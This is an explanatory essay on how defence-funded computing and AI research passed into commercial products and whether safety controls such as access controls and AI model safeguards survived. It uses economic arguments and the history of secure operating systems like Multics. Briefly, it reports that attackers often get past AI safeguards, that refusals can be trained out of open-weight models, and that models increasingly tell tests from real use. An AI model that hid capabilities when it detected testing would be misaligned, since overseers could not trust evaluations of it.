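# Defence funding of AI research and whether safety controls survive commercial release

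## What a safety control is, and how technology passes from defence to the market

Armed forces have paid for much of the research behind modern computing and artificial intelligence (AI). US universities got the vast majority of their computing research funds from the federal government, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Most federal money for AI came from the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. Some military money for computing went to features meant to keep systems secure or people safe. Companies then turned much of the military-funded technology into ordinary products.

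A defence agency might pay for a safety control, such as one that stops a computer program from reading another program's files, and a company might later sell the technology to banks, schools and households. Is the control still in the product, and does it still work? Armed forces now also buy AI models that private firms have built with safeguards, and the same questions apply to those safeguards.

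### Control, security, safety, assurance

A safety control is a feature, procedure or rule meant to prevent harm from a technology. Examples include the child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle and the training that leads an AI model to refuse a request for a nerve gas recipe. Safety controls for AI models are usually called "safeguards".

Security protects a system from attackers. A door lock protects a house, and encryption protects the file that holds an AI company's model. Safety protects people from harm by the system, whether through accident or misuse. An airbag is a safety control, as is a filter that stops a chatbot from recommending a fatal dose of a painkiller.

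Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security, so a person who tricks a model into writing malicious code presents a security problem. They note that the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use under safety. This wider definition suits released technology better, because the same missing safeguard allows both careless and criminal use.

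Intent still matters a great deal to whether a control works, as an example from Lin and colleagues shows. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that a public formula derives from the message. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives, and a mismatch shows that noise has corrupted it. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute the checksum for the new version, so Bob will not notice the change. A message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), lets Bob detect it, because computing the code requires a secret key *k* that the attacker does not have. A buyer who knows only that a product "checks messages for tampering" cannot tell which method it uses.

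A safety control needs assurance, which is evidence that it does what its maker claims. A lift inspector's certificate is one example. For an AI model, assurance may be a report from testers who spent weeks trying to extract forbidden answers. Assurance can be lost even when the control remains. If a company copies a well-tested program and then changes it, the old test results no longer describe the program.

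### Where the control sits

Some controls, like the bottle cap, are part of the product and go wherever it goes. They fail when a manufacturer leaves them out of a cheaper version or ships them switched off, or when the owner removes them.

Other controls are practices that the operator carries out. A bank monitors card payments for fraud, and the provider of an AI model scans requests and closes the accounts of people who abuse it. These controls fail when the operator stops, or when the technology passes to someone who never adopted the practice. Inspecting the product would not reveal the failure, because the control was never part of the product.

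Other controls are written rules in a contract or a statute. A usage policy, for example, sets out what a provider's customers may do with its model. A contract binds only those who signed it, and they can always renegotiate it. To enforce it, somebody has to notice a breach and have the power to act on it.

AI developers tend to combine controls at several stages, so that one failure does not let everything through. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. It also reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be roughly 7 per cent per attempt, so a safeguard's reported failure rate depends heavily on how many attempts are counted.

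Which of these controls can work depends on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its answers. When a provider serves the model itself, the weights stay on its computers. Customers send in text and get text back, and the provider can filter both, keep records, cut off a user or repair a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The download does not include the provider's filters or record-keeping, a new owner can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the copies. Reporting on the 2026 edition of the Bengio survey, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* adds that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

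### Routes out of a defence programme, and one route in

Published research is the loosest of the routes from defence to the market. In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the Pentagon had set up in 1958 to back high-risk research, began paying $3 million a year for work on machines that could follow continuous speech. One project in the programme, at Carnegie Mellon University, pioneered a statistical method, hidden Markov models, and published it. DARPA returned to the field on a large scale in 1984 and held yearly evaluations that drew in firms and foreign universities as well as its own contractors. According to the National Research Council, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques and put them into products. Readers of a paper get the method, but not the guarded rooms and trained staff around the prototype.

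Sometimes the people who did the defence work sell the result themselves. James and Janet Baker, whose doctoral research lay behind the Carnegie Mellon system, founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986 and launched a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words in 1997. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) traces a similar path from a DARPA project of the 2000s to Apple's Siri. A safety control is more likely to survive this route because the engineers who understand it also build the commercial version. They still need customers who will pay for it, as the makers of Multics, an operating system begun with ARPA money, later found.

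When a sponsor releases a working program as open-source code, anyone may run, inspect and change it. The US National Security Agency released SELinux, a set of access controls for the Linux operating system, this way. Users receive the complete safety control, but they may also switch it off.

A network can change operators while it is running. ARPA's network, the ARPANET, linked its first computers in 1969. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) describes the switch to today's internet protocols in 1983 and the founding of NSFNET, a civilian research network, in 1985. Commercial email could not cross the government backbone until 1988, when a federal council let one service, MCI Mail, connect. Its competitors followed, and by 1995 the National Science Foundation had shut down its backbone, but the protocols and users carried over. A rule that the government enforced as operator, such as the ban on commercial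 mail, could last only as long as the government ran the network and wanted the rule.

Technology also passes from the market to defence, with the Pentagon as the customer. Bowne (2023) notes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that private industry now funds and advances most AI, for civilian uses. A model bought from such a firm comes with the firm's safeguards and usage policy, and in 2026 the question of whether these should bind a military buyer reached the US courts.

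### Four questions about survival

To ask whether a control "survived" is to ask several things at once:

1. Did the released product offer the control?
2. Was it on by default?
3. Did people use it?
4. Did it hold when someone tried to remove or defeat it?

In a hypothetical case, an army pays a laboratory for a supply-carrying robot with a sensor that halts it when a person steps into its path. A company sells 1,000 of these robots to warehouses with the sensor installed but switched off, because it also halts the robot for swinging doors. Warehouse managers turn it on in only 150 robots, and workers tired of the stoppages tape over the sensor on 50 of those. The company can truthfully list the sensor as a standard feature, although it works on only 100 of the robots. Many managers would presumably have left the sensor on if the company had shipped it that way, so the default setting should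 be considered separately.

A robot may lack a working sensor for several reasons. The company may have had the sensor and dropped it in a redesign to save money, so that the control was lost in transfer. The army may have kept the sensor secret and licensed only the chassis, in which case the control never transferred. Or the company may have sold robots with the sensor for three years and then deliberately withdrawn the control, disabling the sensor in a software update after customers complained. Neither the warehouse worker with the broken foot nor an engineer who examines the robot can tell which of these happened, even though the remedies differ. A safety standard might have prevented the loss in the redesign, but it could not have obliged the company to fit a sensor whose design the army kept secret. If the control was withdrawn deliberately, whoever made that decision can be asked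 to defend it.

### Who paid for AI

AI began with private funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of the field, and firms such as IBM paid for their own researchers. But the Air Force paid for nearly all of the work that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on there, which led to the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. Such military funding was normal at the time. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh puts the military share of all federal research and development money in the 1950s at about 80 per cent.

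The scale of defence funding changed in 1962, when ARPA opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001) gives the office's 1963 budget as about $12 million, under 5 per cent of ARPA's total. That was enough to make ARPA the main funder of American AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. ARPA spent $2.3 million a year on one large computing project at MIT, and about a third of that went to AI, with few specific objectives attached.

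Scholars disagree about how far defence funding steered AI research. Haigh thinks of the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions, while Yarden Katz, whom he cites, thinks AI has served militarism consistently throughout its history. This disagreement matters for safety controls because a sponsor that asks for nothing in particular has not asked for a safety feature either. On Haigh's reading, much of early AI therefore had no safety controls to lose in commercial release.

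In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Its immediate effect was modest. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970) that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The cuts came to about 2 per cent of that year's research money, and ARPA disqualified nothing. The AI laboratories felt the pressure more gradually, as ARPA's managers began to want interim reports and tangible results from them. The National Research Council treats the amendment as the turning point, while Haigh points to a 1973 law aimed at ARPA itself. He also doubts that the field as a whole suffered, since membership of the main AI interest group in American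 computing grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

Large-scale funding returned with the Strategic Computing Program of 1983, for which DARPA planned $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a pilot's assistant for the Air Force, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy, and about 60 per cent of the money was to go to industry. Federal spending on AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Over that period, the Pentagon consistently supplied more than 90 per cent of the funding for applied research, while its share of funding for basic research fell from 73 to 59 per cent. The programme ended quietly. DARPA gave up the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), moved its computing money to high-performance numerical work.

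DARPA never stopped funding AI research. In the 2000s it paid for the Grand Challenges, the contests that led to the first self-driving cars. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, revived AI in the 2010s, and by about 2015 companies had replaced the military as the main funders of new AI systems.

### What the evidence can bear

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether safety controls survive, and each has limits. Economic theory can explain why a seller would drop a control that buyers cannot see, but it does not show how many sellers did. Archives are better for distinguishing controls that were lost from those that were deliberately withdrawn, since memos and minutes record who decided what. However, they cover only a handful of famous cases, and many histories do not use them. The National Research Council states that its account of AI rests largely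 on published work and interviews, with little from primary records.

Funding records are less reliable than they seem. ARPA disqualified no projects in 1970 for lacking a military purpose, but GAO found that it had read the law more broadly than the services did and had checked its projects at fewer levels. The auditors doubted that several of the projects qualified, including a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioural science. Navy reviewers first disqualified five of 200 physics projects, and in the end 47. Such records show how officials labelled research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) draws instead on Pentagon calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023. These show what the sponsor asked for, though researchers may have done something else with the money.

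Whether a research programme is judged a success depends on who set the test, and when. ARPA's speech project of the 1970s produced a system that at least came close to the project's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fixed the details of the test at the start, and some ARPA managers judged the project a failure.

Tests of released AI models can prove that a safeguard can fail, but not that it will withstand attacks by other testers. Clean results have also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Contracts and court rulings record exactly what the parties promised and what a judge allowed, but seldom what soldiers then type into the model or what it answers.

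## Why sellers drop or keep security: the economic arguments

A company that turns a defence-funded system into a product must decide whether to keep paying for the safety controls that came with it. Economists and security engineers have given reasons why it might stop: buyers may be unable to judge the control, the harm from leaving it out may fall on other people, work on the control may delay the launch, and civilian buyers may want protection from something else. Each argument depends on assumptions that can be false for a particular product, and some sellers have good reasons to keep a control.

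### Buyers cannot judge what they are paying for

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can lose its good products even though buyers would pay for them. In his example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but the buyer does not, so both kinds sell at one price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who expect an even chance of either offer $2,000. Only lemons are offered for sale at that price, so it soon drops to $1,000.

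With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. Akerlof supposes that quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars with *x* below *p*, whose average quality is *p*/2. A buyer values such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, and changing *p* does not help.

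A software company, unlike the owner of a used car, can choose how good to make its product. Akerlof's principle still applies, because when buyers judge products by the average, they reward sellers as a group. A company that spends a million dollars testing its access controls improves the reputation of secure systems in general, and its careless competitors share the benefit.

In *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* (1991), a National Research Council committee reported hearing from vendors that customers told them which security features they would like, but never that they would refuse to buy a product without them. Few customers understood the Orange Book, the Pentagon's 1983 criteria for rating computer security, which run from D (minimal protection) to A1 (a design verified by formal proof). One customer said he did not need what the Orange Book required, then listed among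 his needs complete auditing and mandatory access control (rules that the system enforces on everyone and that ordinary users and programs cannot change), both of which the book covers at length.

The committee also cited a 1990 survey by the trade paper Network World, which found network security systems at 17 per cent of Fortune 1000 sites and 10 per cent of other sites. These figures are weak evidence for the lemons argument, because the committee called the market data limited and of questionable quality, and a site with little worth stealing might sensibly have bought nothing.

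The argument also assumes that the seller knows how good the product is. A blog post, Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), disputes this and calls security a "Market for Silver Bullets", in which sellers know as little as buyers. It cites a Forrester study in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. If the post is right, forcing sellers to disclose what they know would achieve little until somebody found out whether the controls work.

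Even partial disclosure can help when the information exists. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure steered them away from the bad systems, but even with full disclosure they still relied on AI too little. The experiment concerned how well the systems performed, and safety is harder for users to observe.

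### The harm falls on others

A buyer who understood security perfectly might still refuse to pay for it if it mainly protected other people. In early 2000, attackers took over many private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian, cited by Anderson, observed that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect himself, but hardly $1 to stop his machine from attacking Amazon. According to *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, Camp and Wolfram compared the owner of an insecure PC to someone who burns coal without paying for the damage the smoke does. They proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like those used for carbon emissions.

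Economists call a cost that falls on third parties an externality. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. Better product labels would not correct this, because they inform the user, who is not the person harmed.

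### Being early matters more than being safe

Software markets also reward speed, which Anderson attributes to three features. A program becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and users who switch to a competitor lose time and money. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so a company that releases a safer product a year late can lose nearly the whole market. Anderson therefore considers the so-called Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right ..." rational.

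A company that wants its system to dominate also has to attract application developers. Mandatory access control makes their work harder, so it can reduce the system's value even if the control is free. Windows NT came with access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed equally dangerous services, which often made the controls irrelevant.

Unix similarly became less secure through added features, without vendors needing to remove any controls. The National Academies committee considered the original system more secure than most commercial systems in wide use. Academic computer scientists then added remote log-in and remote command execution, largely to connect it to DARPA-sponsored networks. Commercial customers also demanded these features, even though these made Unix harder to secure.

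The committee found that timing also worked against security. The first vendor to introduce a secure product could charge a premium for only a year or two before customers expected the same features as standard. Developing a product took three to six years. Government evaluators tended to start late in that cycle and often issued a rating after newer technology had superseded the product. The database company Sybase began work on its Secure Server in 1985 and released it in February 1990, while the government was still reviewing the criteria for rating databases. The Air Force adopted the product without a rating, and the committee expected a full year of use there before any evaluation came out.

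### Civilian buyers have different enemies

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies". They argued that military policy is mainly about secrecy, keeping information from people without clearance, while businesses care more about integrity, keeping their records from being falsified or corrupted. Businesses therefore need different controls, such as the "well-formed transaction", which lets a clerk change the accounts only through approved programs that keep the books consistent. Another is separation of duty, which stops the employee who orders goods from also approving payment.

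The military side took the paper seriously. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting held in response to it in October 1987. The sponsors included the National Computer Security Center, which rated products against the Orange Book. The following month, Willis Ware's *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987) discussed whether defence and commercial aims could be reconciled. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found the Orange Book weak on integrity, auditing and separation of duty. Many commercial users thought the Orange Book put too much emphasis on preventing disclosure, and vendors got no credit for useful protection that its criteria did not mention.

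The crimes that corporate security officers dealt with support Clark and Wilson's argument. In one typical case, an employee with access to billing records reduced certain customers' bills in return for a fee. He had permission to do everything he did on the computer. A control that stopped people from reading files above their clearance would not have caught him, but a good audit log might have.

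If this argument is right, a vendor that drops a military control may be serving its customers well. In the lemons and externality arguments, by contrast, the market fails to supply something worth having. A historian cannot tell which explanation applies just from finding that a control disappeared. They would also need to know whether civilian users then suffered the harm the control was designed to prevent.

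### Why a seller might keep a control

Akerlof thought some markets with ignorant buyers could avoid collapse. Guarantees put the risk on the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding its other products. Software companies made little use of guarantees. The typical PC licence of 1990 limited the buyer's remedy to a replacement disk, a repair or a refund.

Independent ratings can also inform buyers, but their usefulness depends largely on who pays for them. Anderson credits the Orange Book with one virtue, that the government both carried out the evaluations and relied on them. Under the later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories and could look for the one that asked the fewest questions.

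A large customer can insist on a control. In July 1987 a US directive known as "C2 by '92" gave federal agencies and their contractors until 1992 to equip multiuser systems holding classified or sensitive data with auditing and discretionary access control, under which a file's owner decides who may use it. The National Academies committee reported a widespread belief that the directive stimulated production of C2-level systems. Government buying also helped a secure telephone, the STU-III, whose price fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000. Secure telephones are useless unless the person at the other end has one, so the Pentagon bought several thousand in 1990 and lent most of them to contractors.

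Vendors nevertheless had reason to doubt the government's promises. The committee looked at 30 federal requests for bids from 1989. Five contained no security requirements, only 13 required access control, and only six required auditing. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no available product met it.

Export rules discouraged vendors from building more secure systems. Any system that was rated B3 or above, or would have qualified for such a rating, needed government approval for each foreign sale. The government granted every application over three years, about 15 a year, but major vendors often earned half their revenue abroad and feared the delay. The committee could not separate the effect of the export rules from the effects of high development costs and weak demand.

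Liability can give sellers a reason to keep security even without a large customer. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The banks used similar technology, which makes the comparison useful, though their countries differed in other ways.

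Sellers evidently will pay for strong controls when their own revenue is at risk, so nobody needs to make them liable for those losses. Telephone companies tightened security when people stole their services. Some printer makers, according to Anderson, added cryptographic checks that reduced print quality when the owner installed a rival's toner cartridge.

Finally, a control may be cheap to keep once somebody has built it. Copying software costs little, which encourages companies to rush, but it also lets a vendor spread the cost of a finished control over every copy sold. Once customers expect the control as standard, the vendor can no longer charge extra for it, but removing it could lose sales. Defaults matter because many users do nothing. The committee noted that many failed to install fixes even after vendors had told them of a flaw.

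### A vendor's calculation

Suppose a company sells an operating system that came out of a defence programme and includes mandatory access control. The numbers here are invented. If the company drops the control from the next version, it expects to sell 10,000 copies at a profit of $500 each. Keeping the control would cost $1 million in engineering and testing. It would attract 600 extra buyers and earn a temporary price premium worth $200,000, but it would also delay the launch and break some applications, which would lose the company 1,400 civilian sales.

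| Invented figures, in thousands of dollars | No outside pressure | Purchasing mandate | Full liability | Later version, control already standard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Profit from security-minded buyers | +300 | +300 | +300 | +300 |
| Price premium | +200 | +200 | +200 | 0 |
| Profit from lost sales | −700 | −700 | −700 | −50 |
| Cost of the control | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Government sales kept | 0 | +2,000 | 0 | 0 |
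| Damages avoided | 0 | 0 | +3,000 | 0 |
| Gain from keeping the control | −1,200 | +800 | +1,800 | +150 |

With no outside pressure, the company drops the control. Government agencies account for 4,000 of its 10,000 expected sales, and the mandate allows them to buy only systems with the control, so keeping it protects $2 million in profit. The mandate works only if the company believes the agencies will enforce it. If the company thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that they will waive the rule, the expected benefit falls below the $1.2 million needed to justify keeping the control, and the company drops it.

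Under the mandate, the company could also make more money by selling two editions than by selling one secure product to everyone. For another $300,000, it could maintain an edition with the control for the government and security-minded buyers, and sell its other customers, who are the majority, an edition without it. It would avoid the 1,400 lost sales and gain $1.2 million instead of $800,000.

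Liability applies to every copy. If the control prevents $3 million of harm, keeping it is worthwhile for the company as long as the courts make the company pay for more than 40 per cent of that harm. In the last column, the company keeps the control voluntarily because application developers have adapted to it and buyers expect it, but the difficulty is keeping it through the first version, before that has happened.

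### What the case histories should show

These arguments lead to four predictions, each of which a case history could contradict:

1. A control that breaks applications or slows users down will disappear from the general product within one or two product cycles, unless a mandate or liability supports it. A vendor that left such a control switched on for ordinary customers without this pressure would contradict the prediction.
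2. A control that depends on government purchasing will stay in products made for the government. Large civilian sales, or continued production after the government stopped asking for it, would count against this.
3. Companies will keep controls voluntarily where they pay for the harm themselves, so a bank should hold on to protection against fraud more readily than to military secrecy rules. A company that dropped such a control while its own losses mounted would be a counterexample.
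4. A control that is on by default and rarely gets in the way will last, even if few buyers would have asked for it. The prediction fails if large numbers of owners switch it off, or if the vendor withdraws it despite the low cost.

### Where AI models may be different

An operating-system vendor in 1990 sold disks through shops and might never hear from a buyer, whereas the provider of a hosted AI model handles every request and can see some of the misuse. Buyers can also see more, since anyone can ask a chatbot for something dangerous and check whether it refuses. But they cannot easily tell whether the refusal would withstand a skilled attacker, so the lemons argument applies more to the assurance behind a safeguard than to its presence.

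AI models also reach many users through other companies, such as a travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that serves several competing firms of this kind. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety. The firms then negotiate their access fees, choose their own safety investment, and compete for customers. In the basic model, only the firms bear the losses from accidents, through fines or lost reputation, but the provider still gains from safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

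Each firm invests *k* = max(0, *K* − *n*^ρ) to make up any gap between the level of safety that suits it, *K*, and what the provider's general safety training supplies, *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well that training carries over to the firm's task. Competition generally leads firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit in fees. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but they negotiate with it separately and so cannot arrange this. A minimum safety standard raises investment in the model, but a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

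Tsoy's result weakens the claim that competition always erodes safety, but only for harms that cost the firms money. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement of any regulation, and its main measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. The result applies little to an attack that injures strangers and that nobody traces to a particular chatbot.

Open-weight models put the fourth prediction in doubt. Most owners of an operating system may leave its settings alone, which protects them. But anyone who removes an open-weight model's refusals can publish the altered copy, and others can then use it with no effort. A safeguard in a hosted model can also keep costing money if the provider has to run a filter on every request, so the saving from copying finished software may be smaller.

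A government's purchasing power may also lead sellers to remove security controls. The worked example assumes a government that wants more protection than civilian buyers do, as the Pentagon did when it published the Orange Book. But in 2026 a military buyer objected to a vendor's safeguards, and the same calculation shows that a customer that large can make it profitable to remove a control.

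## Secure operating systems built for the US military and what became of them

The best-documented test of these predictions is a family of secure operating systems that the US military paid for, or urged vendors to build, from the late 1960s to about 1990. An operating system shares out a computer's memory, files and processor among programs, so it also decides which program may read what. The military wanted one that could protect secrets on a machine that people without clearance also used. Most accounts come from people who built, rated or cancelled these systems, so they are detailed but hardly neutral.

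### From locked rooms to shared machines

Early military computers processed secret data in locked vaults, one job at a time. Time-sharing, which ARPA did much to fund in the 1960s, let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, so their programs and data sat side by side in its memory. The first time-sharing systems offered hardly any protection. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls writing a small program called CANCER with a few colleagues at the System Development Corporation, a Pentagon-funded firm in California. It took over the operating system and moved other users' work to make room for theirs.

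MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe how a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Pentagon found that it had no policy covering the case. In October 1967 the Defense Science Board set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. Earlier that year Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told a conference that a properly designed operating system would probably cost no more than 10 per cent extra.

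Ware's group was less hopeful, and concluded in February 1970 that nobody could yet build a secure "open" system, one that protects classified information from uncleared users on the same machine. It also did not expect ordinary commercial software to have the necessary controls, since the makers had not designed for them. The Pentagon classified the report as confidential, so few people in the civilian industry could read it.

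The Air Force still wanted an open system. Its Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews, and it wanted to plan both on the same computers. ARPA had paid the System Development Corporation for a candidate, ADEPT-50, which labelled each new file with the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session. Users in the Pentagon found this maddening because they sometimes could not reopen a file they had written and closed.

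Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that a 1969 review sponsored by the Air Force found the risks of ADEPT-50 too great, and that several projects then dropped plans to use it. Schaefer, who worked on the system, remembers it in service well into the 1970s. Both accounts can be true. ADEPT-50 never went on general sale.

### The idea of a small, checkable kernel

Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate from MIT, thought that Ware's group had listed problems without offering solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study, led by the consultant James P. Anderson. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Whenever "tiger teams" of friendly attackers had tried to break into an existing system, they had succeeded. Repairs did not help much, because they tended to introduce new faults.

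The panel proposed an $8 million research programme built on an idea of Schell's, the reference monitor. This is a single checkpoint that approves or refuses every attempt by a program to reach data. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. No program can go around it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The software part of the checkpoint is called the security kernel. If the kernel works, faults in the rest of the operating system cannot expose secrets, even if an enemy wrote that code. An early demonstration kernel by MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

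A kernel also needs rules to enforce, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote the set that became standard. Let *L*(*x*) be the secrecy level of *x*, rising from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. The first rule, familiar from security clearances, is that a user or program *s* may read a file *f* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*f*). The second is that a program reading *f* may write to a file *g* only if *L*(*g*) ≥ *L*(*f*).

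The second rule guards against the Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly doing something else. If a general with top secret clearance runs a borrowed program that formats reports, the program acts with his permissions and can read his files. Discretionary access control would let it copy them into an unclassified file for a spy to collect. The kernel refuses the copy under the second rule, whatever the general has permitted. This protection is the main advantage of mandatory over discretionary access control.

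### Multics

Multics was the most promising system for trying these ideas. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began designing it in the mid-1960s, with ARPA funding MIT's share, and Honeywell later sold it. The designers imagined a "computer utility" that would serve many customers with conflicting interests, so they made security a goal from the start. The need for security was therefore partly civilian, similar to that of a company renting out computing today.

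Multics gave programmers some protections automatically. A common way to break into a computer is the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more text than it has room for and the surplus spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take control. The Multics programmers wrote in PL/I, a language that gives every piece of text a maximum length and cuts off the excess. The hardware also prevented programs from running data as instructions, and the layout of memory made an overflow less useful to an attacker. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems.

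Paul Karger and Schell knew the weaknesses of Multics because they had broken into it themselves. The Air Force had asked Honeywell to improve Multics for a data centre in the Pentagon, but Honeywell declined, saying it was secure enough. The two officers set out to prove Honeywell wrong. They bought ordinary computer time on the Multics machines at MIT and at Honeywell in Phoenix, and got past the controls without privileged accounts.

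They also planted a trap door, or hidden entrance, in the copy of Multics at MIT from which Honeywell prepared new versions. Honeywell's quality checks missed it, and the company shipped it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless as written, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Karger and Schell hinted at it in the report they published in 1974, but it took about another year before an audit at General Motors, also a Multics customer, found it.

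Karger and Schell nevertheless considered Multics significantly better than its competitors. They judged it good enough for a "benign" setting, in which every user had at least a secret clearance and some of the data was top secret. They wrote that open use would require rebuilding it around a security kernel.

Honeywell then added mandatory access control to Multics under an Air Force contract and included it in the standard product. Karger and Schell think this mattered a great deal, because application developers had to make their software work with the controls. Other vendors later sold similar controls as optional extras, and many application developers never learned about them.

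Multics received a B2 rating under the Orange Book in 1985. Although the Air Force had paid for the work, Honeywell kept the control in its general product for years, which counts against the prediction that a vendor will soon drop such a control. The control disappeared only when Multics itself was discontinued. According to the National Academies committee, by 1990 the French company Bull had taken over Multics and was about to discontinue it in favour of other operating systems. Multics had a loyal following but a discouraging commercial record.

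### Project Guardian

The rebuilding that Karger and Schell called for had already begun. Schell organised Project Guardian, a programme funded by the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell, in which Honeywell, MIT and MITRE would restructure Multics around a kernel. Honeywell would also build a secure minicomputer, the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), to connect the mainframe to its users' terminals.

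In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to all Air Force computer security work. The restructured Multics was still in early design and was never finished. Karger and Schell say the project was succeeding, cost little by Pentagon standards and had support from users in all three services. Lipner's explanation is that headquarters had never fully backed the funding because some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that the Air Force may also have questioned why it should pay to solve a problem the whole Pentagon shared.

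Commercial buyers therefore never had the chance to reject the strongest version of Multics. Its sponsor stopped paying before there was anything to transfer.

### How Unix lost ground

Bell Labs had left the Multics project some years earlier, and its researchers then wrote a much smaller system for their own laboratory. A colleague suggested the name Unics, a pun on an "emasculated" Multics, which later became Unix. Schaefer writes that this laboratory version had no access controls on files because nobody there saw a need for them. The National Academies committee considered the original Unix more secure than most commercial systems then in wide use. Schaefer and the committee may be describing different versions. Even in 1980, most commercial systems had no security features, so a system could be more secure than most of them and still have weak security.

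Universities adopted Unix because it was good for writing software. Their programmers added remote access features to connect it to DARPA-sponsored networks, and each feature gave outsiders another way into machines that owners had previously protected with a locked door.

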